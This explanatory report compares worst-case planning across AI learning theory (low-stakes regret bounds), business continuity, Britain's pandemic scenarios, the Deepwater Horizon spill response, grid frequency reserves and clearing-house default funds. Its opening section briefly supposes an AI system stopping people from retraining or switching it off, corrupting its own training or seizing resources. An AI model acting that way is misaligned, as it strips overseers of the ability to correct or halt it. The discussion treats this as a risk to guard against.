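The target is a limit on the total shortfall, which is the value lost compared with a system that behaved as people wanted throughout:

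Total shortfall = O(ρk√T)

The O means that, for large T, the total shortfall is at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. It can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

Suppose an AI system handles insurance claims. One bad decision can cost at most $2,000, and the company needs 500 decisions to notice a problem and retrain the system. Then ρk is $1 million. If the fixed multiple is 1, the limits are:

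| Number of decisions (T) | Limit on total shortfall | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| 100 million | $10 billion | $100 |
| 10 billion | $100 billion | $10 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and they are weak at first. Below 250,000 decisions, the formula allows more than $2,000 per decision, even though $2,000 is already the worst possible result. Early on, the company's protection is that it can lose no more than $1 million before a correction takes effect. If it can cover that loss and the correction works, it survives to benefit from the improvement.

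Good performance on average is enough here because the company can learn from its mistakes. When customers start making an unfamiliar kind of claim, the system may handle it badly for a while, but the company sees the results and retrains it, so nobody has to foresee every strange claim.

Now suppose that one decision can cost $1 billion. Even if the company could correct the system after every decision, ρk would be $1 billion, and a firm with $400 million of capital would be insolvent before the first correction. With a delay of 500 decisions, ρk is $500 billion. The limit per decision would then fall to $100 only after 25 quintillion decisions, which would take about 800,000 years at a million decisions a second. Over 100 million decisions, a single $1 billion loss adds only $10 to the average cost of each, but the firm would fail before better decisions could make up for the loss.

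The delay k can also be the problem. If an AI system stops people from retraining it or switching it off, both the delay and the harm are unlimited. Christiano's low-stakes setting therefore requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study problems where some mistakes are irreparable. They score each decision by the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, then multiply the scores instead of averaging them. A system that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has an average score of 99.9%, but only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe at all of them.

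Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learning system must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the system could learn the mentor's way of deciding in the absence of catastrophic risk, they give a method whose shortfall and rate of asking for help both approach zero over time.

Some other guarantees avoid the difficulty by covering only what a system does after its past errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the problem with this approach in an example called "Heaven or Hell". Once the system has entered Hell, all its choices are equally good, so any choice counts as optimal. An AI agent that had bankrupted its owner would meet this standard for the same reason.

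The standard proof of a √T limit assumes convexity, a mathematical condition that modern neural networks do not meet. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them anyway but does not prove it. His argument also assumes that people can tell how good each decision was, but for some decisions they may not find out for years.

Christiano also cautions that low stakes for each decision do not make an AI system safe overall. Even if safeguards split every big change into tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI could still do enormous damage if people did not understand what it was doing. Suppose a lender's AI system makes 10 million loans a year and misjudges each one, costing the lender $50 per loan. The lender loses $500 million a year without a single large mistake, and it can't retrain the system to stop until somebody recognises that the loans are bad.

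## How do continuity planners choose a worst case, and how have their plans held up?

When a bank's payments or a hospital's records stop working, people notice at once, and the harm grows by the hour. *Business continuity planning* means deciding in advance how quickly to restore each service, and paying for the means to do it. The main international standard is ISO 22301. ISOQAR's *BS EN ISO 22301 Guide to the Requirements* (2025) describes business continuity as the capability to keep delivering products or services "at acceptable predefined capacities following a disruption". This means an organisation has to decide beforehand how much of a service it will keep going.

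### Planning for the loss of one service

Planners begin with a *business impact analysis*, which measures the harm from losing a service, whatever the cause. Under the guidelines summarised in iTeh's *Security and resilience*, planners first define the kinds of harm that matter and the time frames for measuring them, then rank the organisation's services. They set a recovery time for each important activity and list the resources it depends on. Managers then approve the results.

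A hypothetical company uses AI agents to process medicine orders for 2,000 pharmacies. The agents handle 60,000 orders a day, of which 12,000 are urgent. The company's website and billing system could be down for a week without much harm, so it plans for the ordering service first:

| Length of outage | Total cost to the company | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $50,000 | None, because pharmacies have stock |
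| 12 hours | $300,000 | A few wait until the next day |
| 24 hours | $1 million | Some miss a dose |
| 48 hours | $5 million | Many miss doses and some need hospital treatment |
| 72 hours | $12 million | Some may die |

The second day of the outage costs four times as much as the first. The company decides that 24 hours is the longest outage it can tolerate. BSI's *ISO 22301 implementation guide* calls this the maximum acceptable outage, the time it would take for harm to become unacceptable. The company then sets a *recovery time objective* of 8 hours, which leaves 16 hours to try something else if the first repair fails.

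The company doesn't have to restore everything in that time. BSI's guide also describes a "minimum business continuity objective", the lowest acceptable level of service during a disruption. For this company, it is the 12,000 urgent orders a day.

A *recovery point objective* limits how much recent data the company can lose. If the company copies its records every 15 minutes, it loses at most about 625 orders, which staff can collect again by phone. If it copies them only once a night, it could lose nearly 60,000.

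The planners ask what could stop the service only at this stage. A second data centre would deal with a power cut at the first. But it would not help if a faulty update made the agents order the wrong quantities, because it runs the same model and receives the same orders. To recover from a faulty update, the company needs an older version of the model, a separate copy of the orders, and people who can process orders by hand. It expects each person to handle 15 orders an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour shift, so it trains 100 people to cover the 12,000 urgent orders.

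The company then tests the plan by switching off the agents for a day. Its staff each manage only 9 orders an hour because they keep having to look up dosages. Together they process 7,200 orders, 60% of the minimum. The company learns from the exercise that it needs either 167 people or a faster procedure.

### Severe but plausible disruption

Financial regulators have made some of these steps compulsory. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority require banks, insurers and other financial firms to identify their important services and set an *impact tolerance* for each. This is the most disruption the service can suffer before the disruption causes intolerable harm to customers or endangers the firm or the financial system. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within those tolerances during "severe but plausible" disruptions.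 The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses the same phrase in its 2021 principles on operational resilience.

The British rules do not attach a probability to "severe but plausible". Firms must consider disruptions that differ in kind, severity and length, such as corrupted data, the loss of key staff or the failure of a supplier. When they test a scenario, they assume that the disruption has already happened, so a bank cannot pass by arguing that its data centre rarely fails, just as an aircraft designer cannot rely on a part being very reliable.

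Firms still have to judge which failures are plausible, and they have a financial reason to rule out severe ones. The medicine company may have to pay for a second cloud provider if it accepts that its current one could be down for three days, but it can keep its present arrangements if it decides that six hours is the longest plausible outage.

### Reverse stress tests

In a *reverse stress test*, a firm first works out what would make its business fail, then looks for events that could do that much damage and considers whether any of them is likely enough to act on. British financial regulators have required many firms to run such tests since 2010.

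Suppose the medicine company has $10 million in reserve. If costs rise evenly during the third day, an outage of about 65 hours would use it up. The planners then ask what could stop both the agents and the 100 trained staff for that long. Someone who got an administrator's password that opened the order records and every copy of them could do it by wiping them all, because the staff would then have no orders to process. An AI agent with that password could do the same by mistake. A power cut or a faulty update would not stop both the agents and the staff for that long. The company can greatly reduce the risk of losing all the records by keeping one copy that the password does not open.

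The test doesn't require planners to estimate probabilities at the start, so they are less likely to dismiss a ruinous event before examining it. They can still fail to think of some causes.

A company's ruin may also be the wrong starting point for the test. With $50 million in reserve, the medicine company could survive a much longer outage, but the outage would harm patients just as soon. The company should therefore run the test again, starting from a patient's death instead of its own insolvency.

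### The pandemic that Britain planned for

The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008, as the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies the country might face. For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, meant to be "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk" (quoted in Hallett, 2024, *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic). The 2014 and 2016 assessments left out any scenario with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

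Before Covid-19, the assessments contained only two such scenarios for human infectious disease:

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, the official count of British deaths involving Covid-19 was over 225,000, less than a third of the deaths in the influenza scenario. The comparison is not quite fair, because the influenza figure assumed no countermeasures, while the Covid-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines. Even so, the planners had imagined a large enough disaster, but influenza was the only cause they had imagined for one of that size.

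They based the scenario for other new diseases on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their expert advisers had said such an outbreak was likely, but warned that they could not estimate the probability or impact of anything beyond it. Hallett concludes that the health department made a significant error by basing the scenario on SARS alone.

The two scenarios also left a gap in Britain's equipment and skills. Officials assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and warning the people an infected person has met) would contain a new disease, so they planned for small-scale tracing. They assumed that an influenza pandemic would spread whatever they did, so they planned to cope with the sick instead of stopping the infection. Neither scenario involved national tracing, and Britain had no system it could expand when Covid-19 arrived.

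Officials also had not assessed what a lockdown would do. British economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness called the missing assessment a significant gap.

Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The team lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios, and it relied on building general capabilities that the government could adapt. Some government bodies called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

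Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, and that no government can foresee everything. But SARS and MERS, both coronaviruses, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Hammond's argument for adaptable capabilities is reasonable, but planners need varied scenarios to find out which capabilities they lack. One more scenario, a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza, would have shown that Britain needed large-scale contact tracing.

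The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and instead assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It also recommends that they consider prevention, the combined effects of several emergencies, the effects on vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond.

The UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not be based on a single scenario alone. Its guidance now requires departments to generate several, and the government promised to present the variations more prominently and state their assumptions more clearly. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities. This is consistent with much of Hallett's recommendation, as long as officials also check those capabilities against the other scenarios.

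Some changes came before the inquiry reported. The 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, and in 2023 officials added an analysis of how one risk can cause or worsen another. In autumn 2025 the government ran a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus. It has also promised to pilot, by 2026, a way of assessing risks by how well prepared the country is instead of by how likely they are. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, recommended that each government identify the people most at risk from a future disease and from the measures against it.

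### BP's worst case discharge

American oil companies must plan for a much more precisely defined worst case. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required them by law to prepare for a *worst case discharge*. For an exploratory well, this is the most oil that an uncontrolled blowout could release in a day. The company must also explain how it would support a response for 30 days.

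On 20 April 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil began to pour from the seabed. Published accounts soon gave different figures for the spill BP had planned for. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) cited 250,000 barrels a day, while the Environmental Defense Fund (2010) cited a worst case of 177,400 barrels for sites more than 10 miles offshore. Both figures came from the same appendix to BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009).

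The US Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) confirms that the regional plan's worst case for an exploratory well was 250,000 barrels a day. That figure was for the well BP considered its greatest threat, which was in another part of the Gulf. BP had given a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day for Macondo in a separate drilling plan.

To show that it could respond, BP listed the skimmers (machines that collect oil from the water's surface) that its two contractors could supply. Regulators measured these by their *effective daily recovery capacity*. The rules count only a fifth of the oil that a skimmer could pump in 24 hours, to allow for darkness, waves and thickened oil. Even after that reduction, BP's list came to almost 492,000 barrels a day:

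| Quantity | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Worst case in BP's regional plan | 250,000 |
| Worst case in BP's plan for the Macondo well | 162,000 |
| Rated capacity of the skimmers in the regional plan | 492,000 |
| Estimated flow at the start of the spill | About 60,000 |
| Oil that skimmers collected, averaged over the spill | About 1,700 |

The last figure is a rough calculation. *Task 1* (Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues, 2016), a study for the offshore regulator, reports that 4.2 million barrels entered the Gulf over 87 days. According to an estimate in the Coast Guard's review, equipment at the well captured 17% of the oil and skimmers collected 3%. The well would therefore have released about 5.1 million barrels, of which skimmers recovered some 150,000. That total is less than a third of what BP's list implied skimmers could recover in a single day, even though responders brought in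 more equipment from across the United States and abroad.

### Why the skimmers recovered so little

A skimmer's rating depends on how fast it can pump, but its performance at sea often depends on how much oil it can reach. Suppose a skimmer clears a strip 30 metres wide, moving at half a metre a second for 12 hours. If the oil is 1 millimetre thick, the skimmer can reach about 4,000 barrels. BP's plan includes a chart for judging thickness by colour, and its "dark" oil film is only 0.002 millimetres thick. At that thickness, the same skimmer would reach about 8 barrels in 12 hours, no matter how fast it could pump.

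Responders use floating barriers to gather oil into thicker patches, but they have to reach the oil before it spreads. At Macondo, a safety zone kept many skimmers at least five miles from the well. In *How Much is Enough*, an analysis from the offshore regulator, Caplis adds that oil can evaporate, mix into the water or become too viscous for skimmers to recover efficiently.

Storage was another limit. The vessels and barges in BP's plan could hold about 300,000 barrels of liquid. Skimmers working at their rated capacity would have filled them in about 15 hours, then had to stop until someone emptied them.

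Other methods did better. Responders burned about 5% of the oil and broke up about 8% with chemicals. The most successful equipment captured 17% at the well, but engineers had to design and build it after the spill began. The rules had not required BP to plan for containing oil at the seabed.

The rules also required too little planning for long spills. BP had to plan for 30 days, but the oil flowed for 87. A separate government plan for the Louisiana coast used a tanker collision that spilled a total of 1 million barrels as its worst case. Its blowout scenario was only 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day.

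Buchholz and colleagues later modelled spills that continued until crews completed a relief well, a second well drilled to stop the flow from the first. In the largest, about 449,000 barrels a day escaped for 182 days. The total of 81.7 million barrels is more than 19 times the amount that entered the Gulf in 2010.

Planning for a worst case may still have helped. The government's public estimate of the flow stayed at 5,000 barrels a day for a month, a twelfth of the true rate. Responders said they had ignored this estimate and prepared for the worst case, according to *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft paper by staff of the national commission that investigated the spill. The staff had not finished checking that claim. The first worst-case figure responders received was 162,000 barrels a day, from BP's drilling plan, but a senior official said the Coast Guard did not find that figure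 credible. An updated estimate on 23 April put the worst case at 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, and by early May BP had lowered it to 60,000. These later figures were much closer to the true rate than the public estimate was.

### How regulators revised the measure

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates American offshore drilling, first changed its advice on what a plan should contain. It encouraged companies to describe a specific response strategy for every worst case in a regional plan, taking the spill's location into account (BSEE, 2012).

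The bureau then developed a new measure of skimming equipment, *estimated recovery system potential*, and published a calculator for it in 2016. The calculator covers the whole system rather than just the pump, including how much area the equipment can sweep and how much oil it is likely to encounter. The bureau produced similar calculators for burning oil and for breaking it up with sprayed chemicals.

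Caplis warns regulators against simply replacing the old number with the new one. The calculators can compare one set of equipment with another, but they cannot predict how much oil the equipment will recover in a real spill. In the bureau's simulations of nine large blowouts, skimmers removed between 5% and 56% of the oil. Most of the results were below 20%, even where the rated capacity was well above the daily flow. The weather mattered more than the ratio of capacity to flow. More skimmers generally helped, but with diminishing returns in poor conditions. Adding chemical dispersants nearly always kept more oil off the surface and shore than adding many more skimmers.

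Caplis concludes that no stockpile can recover all the oil from a large offshore spill. A regulator can still decide how much equipment is worth keeping ready, but has to tell the public how much oil will probably go unrecovered.

### Two different faults

Britain's main mistake was to choose too narrow a scenario. Its planners prepared for an enormous number of deaths, but only from influenza, and did not consider how to stop the disease spreading. More hospital beds or influenza drugs would not have given the country a national tracing system.

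BP and its regulators mainly made a different mistake, counting capacity that did not work in the field. Their worst case was more than four times the actual flow, and the skimmers on their list could supposedly handle almost twice that worst case. Planning for an even larger spill would have led BP to list more skimmers, which thin oil, limited storage and bad weather would have hampered in the same way. The scenario was also too narrow, since nobody had planned for a leak that lasted three months or for containing it at the seabed.

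Ordinary incidents rarely reveal either fault. According to the Coast Guard's review, the American response system dealt effectively with about 1,500 oil spills a year, but almost all were far smaller than Deepwater Horizon. Better prevention had also made large spills rarer, so fewer Coast Guard staff had worked on one, and the service came to believe it needed fewer people and less equipment.

Planners can check on paper whether a scenario is too narrow by changing the cause, the length of the disruption and the assumptions about what responders can do. To find out whether their response capacity works, they have to test it under realistic conditions. An AI company might list 20 engineers who can switch off a faulty agent. If it calls them without warning at three in the morning, it may find that 12 answer and only 5 have a working password.

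## How do power grids and clearing houses decide how much reserve to hold?

Power grid operators hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss they expect. Grids lose generators often, so operators soon learn whether their reserve works, whereas an oil company can go decades without a large blowout. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in financial markets, similarly size their funds to cover the failure of their largest one or two members. Grid operators and clearing houses both publish much of the arithmetic they use to set these amounts.

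### Why frequency falls when a generator trips

British mains current alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second, and the turbines in conventional power stations spin in step with it. If one station suddenly disconnects, or "trips", demand stays the same, and the remaining machines make up the shortfall from the energy in their own spinning parts. This slows them down and lowers the frequency across the whole grid.

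Engineers call that stored energy *inertia* and measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). One GVA.s can supply a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), for one second. The more inertia a grid has, the more slowly its frequency falls at first:

Initial fall in Hz per second = (50 × lost power in GW) / (2 × remaining inertia in GVA.s)

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, expects its largest future loss of generation to be 1,800 MW. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), the grid needs 90 GVA.s of inertia after such a loss to keep frequency from falling faster than 0.5 Hz a second. The lost unit would remove another 12 GVA.s, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s before the loss.

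If frequency fell by 0.5 Hz a second, it would drop from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz in 2.4 seconds. At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays start cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid, and they cut off more if frequency keeps falling. Below 47 Hz, generators may disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole system would probably collapse.

Inertia only slows the fall in frequency. To stop it, the operator needs extra power, or less demand, roughly equal to what the grid has lost. Batteries now provide much of this reserve. In Dynamic Containment, NESO's fastest service, a battery must start to respond within about half a second and be able to reach full output within a second.

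A grid operator looks for the generator or cable whose loss would do the most harm at that moment and holds enough reserve to replace it. With less reserve, one ordinary breakdown could cut off customers, while any extra would sit idle unless two failures happened at once.

### The blackout of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was working normally again about 20 seconds later. The grid's operator at the time, National Grid ESO, was holding reserve for the loss of its largest source of power, which was 1,000 MW. Its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) sets out what the grid lost:

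| What disconnected | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small local generators, when the lightning disturbed the voltage | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Most of the output of Hornsea, an offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| The steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| More small generators, because frequency was falling fast | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |
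| A second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW | 1,878 MW |

The 350 MW of small generators had relays meant to disconnect them if a fault cut their area off from the main grid. The relays detected this from how fast frequency was changing, and the most sensitive acted at 0.125 Hz a second. The grid had about 210 GVA.s of inertia that afternoon, so by the formula above, the first 1,131 MW of losses would have made frequency fall at about 0.13 Hz a second. That was just fast enough to set off relays in areas still connected to the main grid.

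The reserve stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and frequency had climbed back to 49.2 Hz when the first gas turbine tripped. The operator had already used all its reserve, so frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and the relays cut off about 5% of demand, leaving 1.1 million customers without power for between 15 and 45 minutes. The loss stood at 1,691 MW when they were cut off, and the final 187 MW of generation was lost afterwards.

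The grid was back at 50 Hz within five minutes, but other services took longer to recover. About 60 trains shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and half of them couldn't restart until a technician visited. *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, gives a total of more than 500 disrupted rail services. Ipswich hospital lost power because of its own protection system. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million to an industry fund.

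The largest loss in the table, 737 MW at Hornsea, was smaller than the 1,000 MW reserve, so the operator could have replaced it if nothing else had failed. But all the losses followed from one lightning strike, and together they came to 1,878 MW. The reserve rule counted each piece of equipment as a separate failure. Under the aviation regulators' rule, which treats failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent, the worst single failure would have been the full 1,878 MW.

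The operator could reasonably expect the first 150 MW of losses, because small generators often disconnect after lightning. The grid's rules required two large power stations to keep running through a brief dip in voltage, and the operator did not expect them to fail to do so. Ofgem found no failing by the operator that had contributed to the blackout, but it recommended a review of the standard. Since 2021 the operator has had to publish a regular assessment of which losses it will cover, at what cost, and what risk remains.

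### What £173 million a year buys

NESO sorts possible losses into three groups. The first is the failure of one unit, such as a generator or an undersea cable, along with any small generators that trip because the failure makes frequency fall quickly. The second is a network fault that disconnects one or more units and disrupts small generators nearby. The third is a "simultaneous event", in which several units trip at nearly the same time.

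In its 2025 report, NESO proposed to continue securing every loss in the first group by holding enough inertia and reserve to keep frequency above 49.2 Hz. It would not buy extra protection to cover every loss in the other two groups, although reserve held for the largest unit also covers many of them.

The cost would be about £173 million a year, of which £101 million pays for inertia. NESO gets more inertia by paying gas power stations to run when they otherwise would not. At the prices in NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report Data Handbook* (2025), a gas plant running at 250 MW costs £112.50 per megawatt-hour, plus £42.50 to reduce output elsewhere. That comes to £38,750 an hour for 3 GVA.s of inertia. NESO calculated that it could save £96 million a year by lowering the minimum inertia from 120 GVA.s to 102 GVA.s and relying more on batteries.

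Batteries are much cheaper. NESO proposed to hold 200 MW of battery reserve beyond what the largest unit requires, at a cost of £3.2 million a year, or about £370 an hour. It compared several amounts:

| Extra reserve | Extra cost per year | Fall below 49.2 Hz | Fall below 48.8 Hz, where customers lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.6 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years |
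| 200 MW | £3.2 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.8 million | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.5 million | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years |

Each extra 100 MW of reserve costs the same but reduces the risk by less than the one before. The first works out at about £25 million for each fall below 49.2 Hz that it prevents, the second at about £50 million and the third at about £200 million. NESO chose to stop at 200 MW. However, a fall to 49.2 Hz does not cut off any customers, and the extra reserve hardly changes the risk of a fall to 48.8 Hz, the level at which some are cut off.

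This is because the last column depends mostly on a very large simultaneous event, often of more than 2,000 MW, that would overwhelm the reserve even with another 200 MW. NESO explains in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) that six years of data implied such an event about once in 272 years, but that it assumed once in 30 years to be cautious. That assumption appears to account for nearly all of the published once-in-30-years figure. The caution is sensible, because an event that happens once in 30 years on average has about an 82% chance of not happening in any given six years. Still, the published figure is a better guide to NESO's judgement than to how often Britain will have blackouts.

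NESO estimated that covering every simultaneous event would cost another £20 million a year, much less than it expected to save on inertia. Its 2022 estimate was £370 million, before it based the calculation on batteries. The main obstacle now is supply, because NESO would at times need up to 3,000 MW of Dynamic Containment, far more than the market could provide. Buying that much could also push the price well above the one used in the estimate.

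NESO had also underestimated how often simultaneous events happen. It had assumed that a large one, though smaller than the extreme case above, would happen once in 20 years. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, it raised the rate to 0.73 a year, nearly 15 times as high. On 14 March 2025, three generating units tripped almost together and the grid lost about 1,800 MW, nearly as much as in 2019, but this time the relays did not cut anyone off. The grid had about 276 GVA.s of inertia, more than in 2019, and the newer battery services.

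### Keith Bell's review

Ofgem asked Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde, to check NESO's work. His *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) starts with a diagram that plots events by their probability and their impact, measured by how much demand would lose power. A curve joins events with the same expected loss of power, such as one that cuts off 100 MW once a year and one that cuts off 1,000 MW once in ten years. If society decides that this is the most risk it will accept, the operator must act on anything above the curve.

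In two regions of the diagram, planners don't use the curve to decide what to guard against. They ignore events that are very improbable, and they guard against very large impacts whatever the cause or probability. The relays that cut off customers when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz are a safeguard against these large impacts. They work even if nobody foresaw the particular combination of failures, and in 2019 they kept a combination that nobody had planned for from bringing down the whole grid.

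Bell points out that the diagram shows events one at a time, but the total risk from all of them is what matters. An action that reduces one risk may increase another. A blackout is also hard to price, because the harm depends on who loses power, what they were using it for and how long the outage lasts. NESO's method compares costs with probabilities but doesn't specify what probability is acceptable.

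Bell supported the general approach and thought that NESO could reduce inertia without undue risk. Bell's main criticism was that NESO had published little evidence that its simulations matched real events, and little about how it had arrived at its probabilities. When asked whether the risk of a fall below 49.2 Hz was really as low as once in 23 years, Bell could not tell from what NESO had published. NESO had hired the consultancy Accenture for an independent review, but Bell thought this added little because Accenture checked only whether NESO had followed its own process.

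NESO's model also treats the whole country as a single point. After a fault, frequency and voltage differ from place to place, so relays may trip generators in one region but not in another. A simple model can still be useful if it makes cautious assumptions about such effects. Bell thought NESO had often done so but had not explained it clearly enough.

Another concern was the last line of defence, in which relays cut off districts to reduce demand. This also disconnects the districts' solar panels and small generators, so the grid loses supply too. As with BP's skimmers, the scheme may deliver less than its rated capacity. NESO last reviewed it fully in 2001, when there was much less local generation, and plans to begin a new review in 2026 that will probably run into 2027.

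Bell thought that generators failing to ride out a network fault, the problem in 2019, might explain many of the losses that NESO classed as simultaneous. Those losses would then be common-cause failures rather than coincidences, and the remedy would be to make generators comply with the rules as well as to buy more reserve.

Even the grid's written standard doesn't make clear what counts as a single failure. Bell imagined a short circuit on a power line that disconnects a large power station and also trips small generators nearby. The standard requires the operator to keep frequency acceptable after a fault on that line. But it was not clear to Bell whether NESO, in its report, counted this as one event, which the operator must secure against, or as several, which it need not. After another blackout, investigators might be unable to tell whether the operator had met its obligations.

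### The regulator's decision

Ofgem had an early version of Bell's review when it first ruled on NESO's proposals. It declined to approve them in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), published on 12 December. Ofgem accepted NESO's criteria but found that NESO had not shown quantitatively why its proposals struck the right balance between cost and remaining risk. It gave NESO until 31 March 2026 to provide more evidence.

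In its supplementary report, NESO explained the probabilities and showed that a simulation of the March 2025 event closely matched the recorded frequency. NESO also slowed the planned reduction in minimum inertia, which was to take five weeks. It would lower the minimum to 110 GVA.s, watch the grid for at least ten weeks, and continue to 102 GVA.s only if the grid had behaved as expected. It would reverse the change if it saw a serious problem.

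Ofgem approved the plan on 28 May 2026 and corrected an earlier figure. In December, it had put the existing risk of a fall below 49.2 Hz at once in 23 years. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) puts the existing risk at once in 7.3 years and gives once in 23 years as the risk with the extra 200 MW. The 7.3-year figure leaves out the 100 MW of extra reserve that NESO was already supposed to hold. With that reserve, the risk is about once in 13 years, according to NESO's table. A company's board could easily mix up its own figures in the same way.

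Ofgem dropped the requirement for a 2026 edition of the risk report in its 5 March decision, *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard (“SQSS”)* (2026), and set a deadline of 1 April 2027 for the next edition. NESO needs about six months to produce a report, and the 2026 edition was due a day after the resubmitted 2025 one. In the meantime, NESO follows the most recently approved edition.

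### How a clearing house sizes its fund

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. If one trader agrees to sell electricity to another next winter, the clearing house buys from the seller and sells to the buyer. If either side defaults, the other still gets what it was promised. The clearing house then has to sell or replace the defaulter's trades, perhaps at a large loss.

A clearing house's first protection is *margin*, the collateral that each member posts against its own trades. Margin covers the price moves on nearly all days, much like value at risk. The *default fund* is for the remaining days. All members contribute to it, so one member's contribution can pay for another's failure.

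To size the fund, the clearing house imagines market shocks that are "extreme but plausible", such as the worst price swings on record or worse ones that have not yet happened. For each shock, it calculates how much every member would lose beyond its margin. Suppose a clearing house for electricity trades has three members:

| Member | Loss beyond margin if prices double | Loss beyond margin if prices halve |
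|---|---|---|
| A | €80 million | None |
| B | None | €70 million |
| C | €30 million | €50 million |

Under a one-member standard, the clearing house needs €80 million to cover member A if prices double. Under a two-member standard, it needs €120 million to cover members B and C if prices halve. It does not need €150 million for A and B together, because prices cannot double and halve at the same time.

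International standards that central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012 require every clearing house to hold enough to cover the default of at least its largest member. Clearing houses that handle especially complex risks, or that matter to the financial systems of several countries, must cover the default of their two largest. European Union law requires all clearing houses to cover two. The international standards count a member and its affiliated companies as one, since trouble at one company in a group often spreads to the others. This avoids part of the mistake the grid operator made in 2019, when it counted generators separately even though one fault could trip several.

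The planner assumes that the largest members default, as a nuclear designer assumes a design-basis accident, but must use judgement to choose the market shocks. If the shocks are too mild, the clearing house can meet a standard that requires it to cover the default of two members and still hold too little to cover one.

### The Nasdaq default of September 2018

Nasdaq Clearing, based in Stockholm, cleared trades in Nordic and German electricity. One of its members was Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded his own money and had bet heavily that the gap between Nordic and German prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018, the gap widened by about 17 times its usual daily change. Aas could not pay the extra margin, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next day.

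Nasdaq auctioned the trades to a small group of other members. After Aas's collateral ran out, €114 million of losses remained. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million and the default fund covered the other €107 million, so members who had nothing to do with the bet paid for most of the remaining losses.

Nasdaq had earlier disclosed the largest losses that its stress tests had produced:

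| Measure | Amount | Compared with the actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier peak estimate for one member's default | €94 million | €20 million too low |
| Actual loss from one member's default | €114 million | |
| Earlier peak estimate for two members' defaults | €116 million | €2 million more |

One trader therefore caused a loss 21% larger than the peak estimate for a single member. Nasdaq would have run out if it had held exactly €94 million, and with €116 million it would have had €2 million left while the market was still unsettled and before Nasdaq had collected new contributions.

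Nasdaq had enlarged the fund shortly before the loss, which used up about two-thirds of it. The remaining third gave Nasdaq some protection against another default while the surviving members replaced the money. Without the enlargement, the first default might have left the clearing house with almost nothing to cover a second.

The estimate may have been too low partly because the bet was so large. A stress test can apply a price shock to a portfolio, but when a very large portfolio is auctioned to few bidders, they will also demand a discount, so the loss can be larger than the price change alone would cause.

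The money set aside for a second member's failure went to cover losses above the estimate for the first. NESO's extra 200 MW serves a similar purpose, since it isn't tied to any particular generator and is available for failures that aren't on the list of single failures. But neither reserve can cover two surprises at once. If another Nasdaq member had failed that same week, only a third of the fund would have been left to cover its losses.

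## How can the worst plausible failure of an AI system be estimated?

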